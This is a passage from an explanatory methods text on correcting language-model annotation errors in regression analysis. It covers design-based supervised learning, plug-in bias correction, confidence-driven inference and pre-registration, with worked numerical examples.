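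The five newest models never labelled more than 2 of the 100 reviews as AI-generated. The slightly older Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled up to 13 when it received the reviews in batches of ten. In the food diaries, only 2 of about 180 combinations reached 59 per cent, which Thomas and colleagues give as the threshold for statistical significance. But each of these tasks measured a single share in one collection, so they don't show whether recent models make different errors for different groups. Such differences are the main cause of false findings in comparisons.

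### Design-based supervised learning

If a researcher has some human labels, they can use them to remove the model's errors from the regression. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a method called design-based supervised learning. It works as follows:

1. A language model labels every text.
2. The researcher decides the probability, π, with which each text will go to human coders. The probabilities can differ between texts, but the researcher has to know them and none can be zero.
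3. Coders label the chosen texts.
4. The researcher divides all the texts into, say, five parts. For each part, they use the hand-labelled texts in the other four to fit a small statistical model that predicts the human label from the language model's label and other known facts, such as the speaker's party.
5. For each text, they calculate a debiased label.
6. They run the planned regression on the debiased labels.

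The formula in step 5 is:

debiased label = predicted label + (R / π) × (human label − predicted label)

R is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 if not. Each hand-labelled text represents 1 / π texts, so the language model's error on it is counted 1 / π times. On average, this cancels the model's errors across the whole collection, however inaccurate the model is.

Suppose two parties gave 5,000 speeches each and a model labels all 10,000. Coders label 200 of them, a random 100 from each party, so π is 0.02 and 1 / π is 50. To keep the example simple, the model's own label serves as the predicted label. The debiased labels are then:

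| Speech | Debiased label |
|---|---|
| No human label | The model's label, 0 or 1 |
| Human and model agree | The shared label, 0 or 1 |
| Model says populist, human says not | 1 + 50 × (0 − 1) = −49 |
| Model says not populist, human says populist | 0 + 50 × (1 − 0) = 50 |

Values such as −49 make no sense for a single speech, but only the averages matter. The model labels 1,000 of party A's speeches populist. In the sample of 100, it has 8 false positives and 3 misses, so the debiased total is 1,000 − (8 × 50) + (3 × 50) = 750. For party B, the model labels 600 speeches populist, with 2 false positives and 5 misses in the sample, and the total is 600 − (2 × 50) + (5 × 50) = 750. The results, with 95 per cent margins of error, are:

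| | Party A | Party B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 model labels | 20% | 12% | 8 points, ± 1.4 |
| 200 human labels | 15% | 15% | 0 points, ± 9.9 |
| Debiased labels | 15% | 15% | 0 points, ± 8.4 |

The model labels alone give a highly significant difference that does not exist. Their margin of error of 1.4 points reflects only the sampling of speeches and does not include the model's errors. The debiased labels remove the false finding, but their margin of error is much wider because it depends mainly on the 200 human labels.

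Egami and colleagues found the same pattern in tests on real datasets. In one misinformation task, a model labelled 78 per cent of texts correctly, but the share estimated from its uncorrected labels was off by 9 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true share in only 0.6 per cent of simulations. After correction with 100 human labels, the intervals contained it 96 per cent of the time.

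The correction improves more on human labels alone when the model is more accurate. On the misinformation task, the typical error fell from 5.0 points with human labels alone to 4.3 with the correction, about the same reduction as adding 35 per cent more human labels. On a toxicity task, where the model was right only 57 per cent of the time, the error fell only from 5.0 to 4.9.

The method applies when the model's labels are the outcome in a regression, not an explanatory variable, and the whole collection exists before labelling starts. Like prediction-powered inference, it reproduces any mistakes the coders share.

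The economists Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan propose a similar approach in *Large Language Models: An Applied Econometric Framework* (2025). They argue that anyone who uses model output as a measurement needs some human-labelled data, because the errors are otherwise unknown. In their correction, which Thomas and colleagues call a plug-in bias correction, the researcher first runs the regression on the model's labels for all the texts. The researcher then runs it twice on the hand-labelled sample, once with the model's labels and once with the human ones, and subtracts the gap between these two results from the first estimate. In the example, the model's difference is 8 points in both the full collection and the sample, and the human difference is 0, so the corrected difference is 8 − (8 − 0) = 0.

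### Confidence-driven inference

With random sampling, human coders label many texts that the model already labels correctly. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, send coders more of the texts that the model is likely to get wrong.

The language model labels each text and outputs a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the label is to be right. Human coders label a first batch, and the researcher fits a small model that uses this score to predict the language model's chance of error. Each remaining text goes to the coders with a probability proportional to the square root of its predicted chance of error. A text with a 25 per cent chance of error is five times as likely to be chosen as one with a 1 per cent chance, because the square roots are 0.5 and 0.1. The researcher refits the error model after every 50 or 100 new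 human labels.

For a single share, the estimate is the average over all texts of:

λ × model label + (R / π) × (human label − λ × model label)

As in the improved version of prediction-powered inference, λ sets how much the estimate relies on the model's labels and falls to 0 if they are useless. The same approach works for regression coefficients.

On tasks about politeness, stance and media bias, Gligorić and colleagues' method needed over 25 per cent fewer human labels for the same precision. They show that in large samples it does at least as well as human labels alone when both use the same rule to choose which texts people label. But if the model's stated confidence is misleading, that rule can send coders the wrong texts, and a random sample of the same size might do better.

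### When a correction beats human labels alone

Baumann and colleagues compared 21 ways of combining human and model labels, including both of these methods. The simplest was to ignore the model and run the regression on the human labels. With 100 human labels, this produced false findings in about 10 per cent of the comparisons with no significant difference. Using human labels where they existed and model labels for the rest, without a correction, produced false findings in 30 to 38 per cent.

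Confidence-driven inference reduced false findings to about the intended 5 per cent with as few as 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also reduced them substantially. But both missed many more real differences than the uncorrected mixture, by up to 60 percentage points. In the worked example, if the true difference between the parties were 8 points, a corrected estimate with a margin of 8.4 would detect it a little under half the time, and the 200 human labels alone about a third of the time. The uncorrected labels would nearly always give a significant result, but they would also give one if there were no difference.

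In theory, a correction should do at least as well as human labels alone if the model is any good. With a large collection, random sampling and the best choice of λ, the number of human labels needed for a given precision is multiplied by about 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the model's labels and the human labels within a group:

| Correlation (r) | Human labels needed, compared with 100 for human labels alone |
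|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 19 |

A correction is therefore useful when the model agrees closely with the coders in every group and there are enough human labels to estimate the model's errors reliably. The correction saves almost no human labeling if the model is weak, and 100 human labels are too few if the construct is rare.

Correcting model labels with human labels worked less well in practice than in theory. With 1,000 human labels, Baumann and colleagues found that the human labels alone missed fewer findings, at any given rate of false findings, than any combination with model labels. Their overall risk was about 20 per cent. Desai and colleagues also warn that such corrections tend to bring small improvements and are not guaranteed to help in a particular case.

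The small size of the datasets may explain part of this result. None had more than about 10,000 texts, and some were much smaller. In a collection of 1,599 news texts, for example, 1,000 human labels cover 63 per cent of the texts used to produce the reference result. A researcher with a million texts would not have this advantage.

For a new claim, where a false finding would do the most harm, a researcher can use either human labels alone or a corrected estimate. To choose, they could check on a first batch of human labels whether the correction narrows the interval. Baumann and colleagues found that, with very few human labels, adding labels from a strong model lowered the overall risk, though mixing the two without correction still produced many false findings. Choosing the model that did best on the human-labelled sample lowered the risk by about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o.

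### Registering the choices in advance

A correction doesn't prevent p-hacking, in which a researcher runs the analysis with many prompts and reports only one that gave a significant result. Each corrected test still has about a 5 per cent chance of a false finding, so 90 attempts make at least one false finding much more likely.

One safeguard is to publish a dated plan before the analysis. The plan should state the exact model and version, the full prompt, the temperature, how the program reads the model's answers, and how it handles unreadable ones. If the model gives graded scores, the plan should also state the cutoff, because a researcher who picks it afterwards can choose between very different results. Baumann and colleagues also recommend reporting the results for every combination of settings in the plan, because a finding that has to hold across several prompts or models is harder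 to produce by choosing settings selectively.

Researchers often need to see some texts before they can write a good prompt. Schwitter, Bach and Klamm (2026), in *Text as Data and Causal Inference in Sociology*, recommend splitting the collection in two. The researcher develops the codebook, labelling scheme and cutoff on the first part, and uses the second only once, to test the hypothesis. This is the same safeguard as fitting and testing a cutoff on separate samples.

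Researchers can run an existing model before they register a plan for using its labels, then register only the prompt that gave the desired result. They cannot do this with a new survey, because its data do not exist yet. Thomas and colleagues therefore propose registering a rule for choosing a model that has not been released yet. The researcher finalises the prompt on current models, lists the model families that qualify, and runs the analysis on the first qualifying model released after that. Over the period they studied, the average wait would have been 14.5 days.

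To test the idea, they checked whether each false result a prompt had produced also appeared with the next model. The result disappeared in 17 of 23 cases for the peer reviews and 32 of 44 for the food diaries. In their own experiment, which they registered in advance, 6 of 7 false results disappeared with the next model. When they created real differences in the food diaries, the next model detected them about as often as a repeat with the same model did.

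The food diary figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Thomas and colleagues counted a result as false if at least 53 of 100 pairs pointed the wrong way, which is well within the range of chance. About 24 per cent of all combinations reached this mark, so a combination picked at random would fall short of it 76 per cent of the time. The observed rate of 73 per cent is about what one would expect if a false result with one model did not predict a false result with the next, and testing the same model on fresh texts might have worked as well.

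For the reviews, only 12 per cent of combinations reached the mark, so the false results carried over to the next model more often than expected by chance. Waiting for a new model also can't remove a bias that successive models share, such as the dialect bias Törnberg found.
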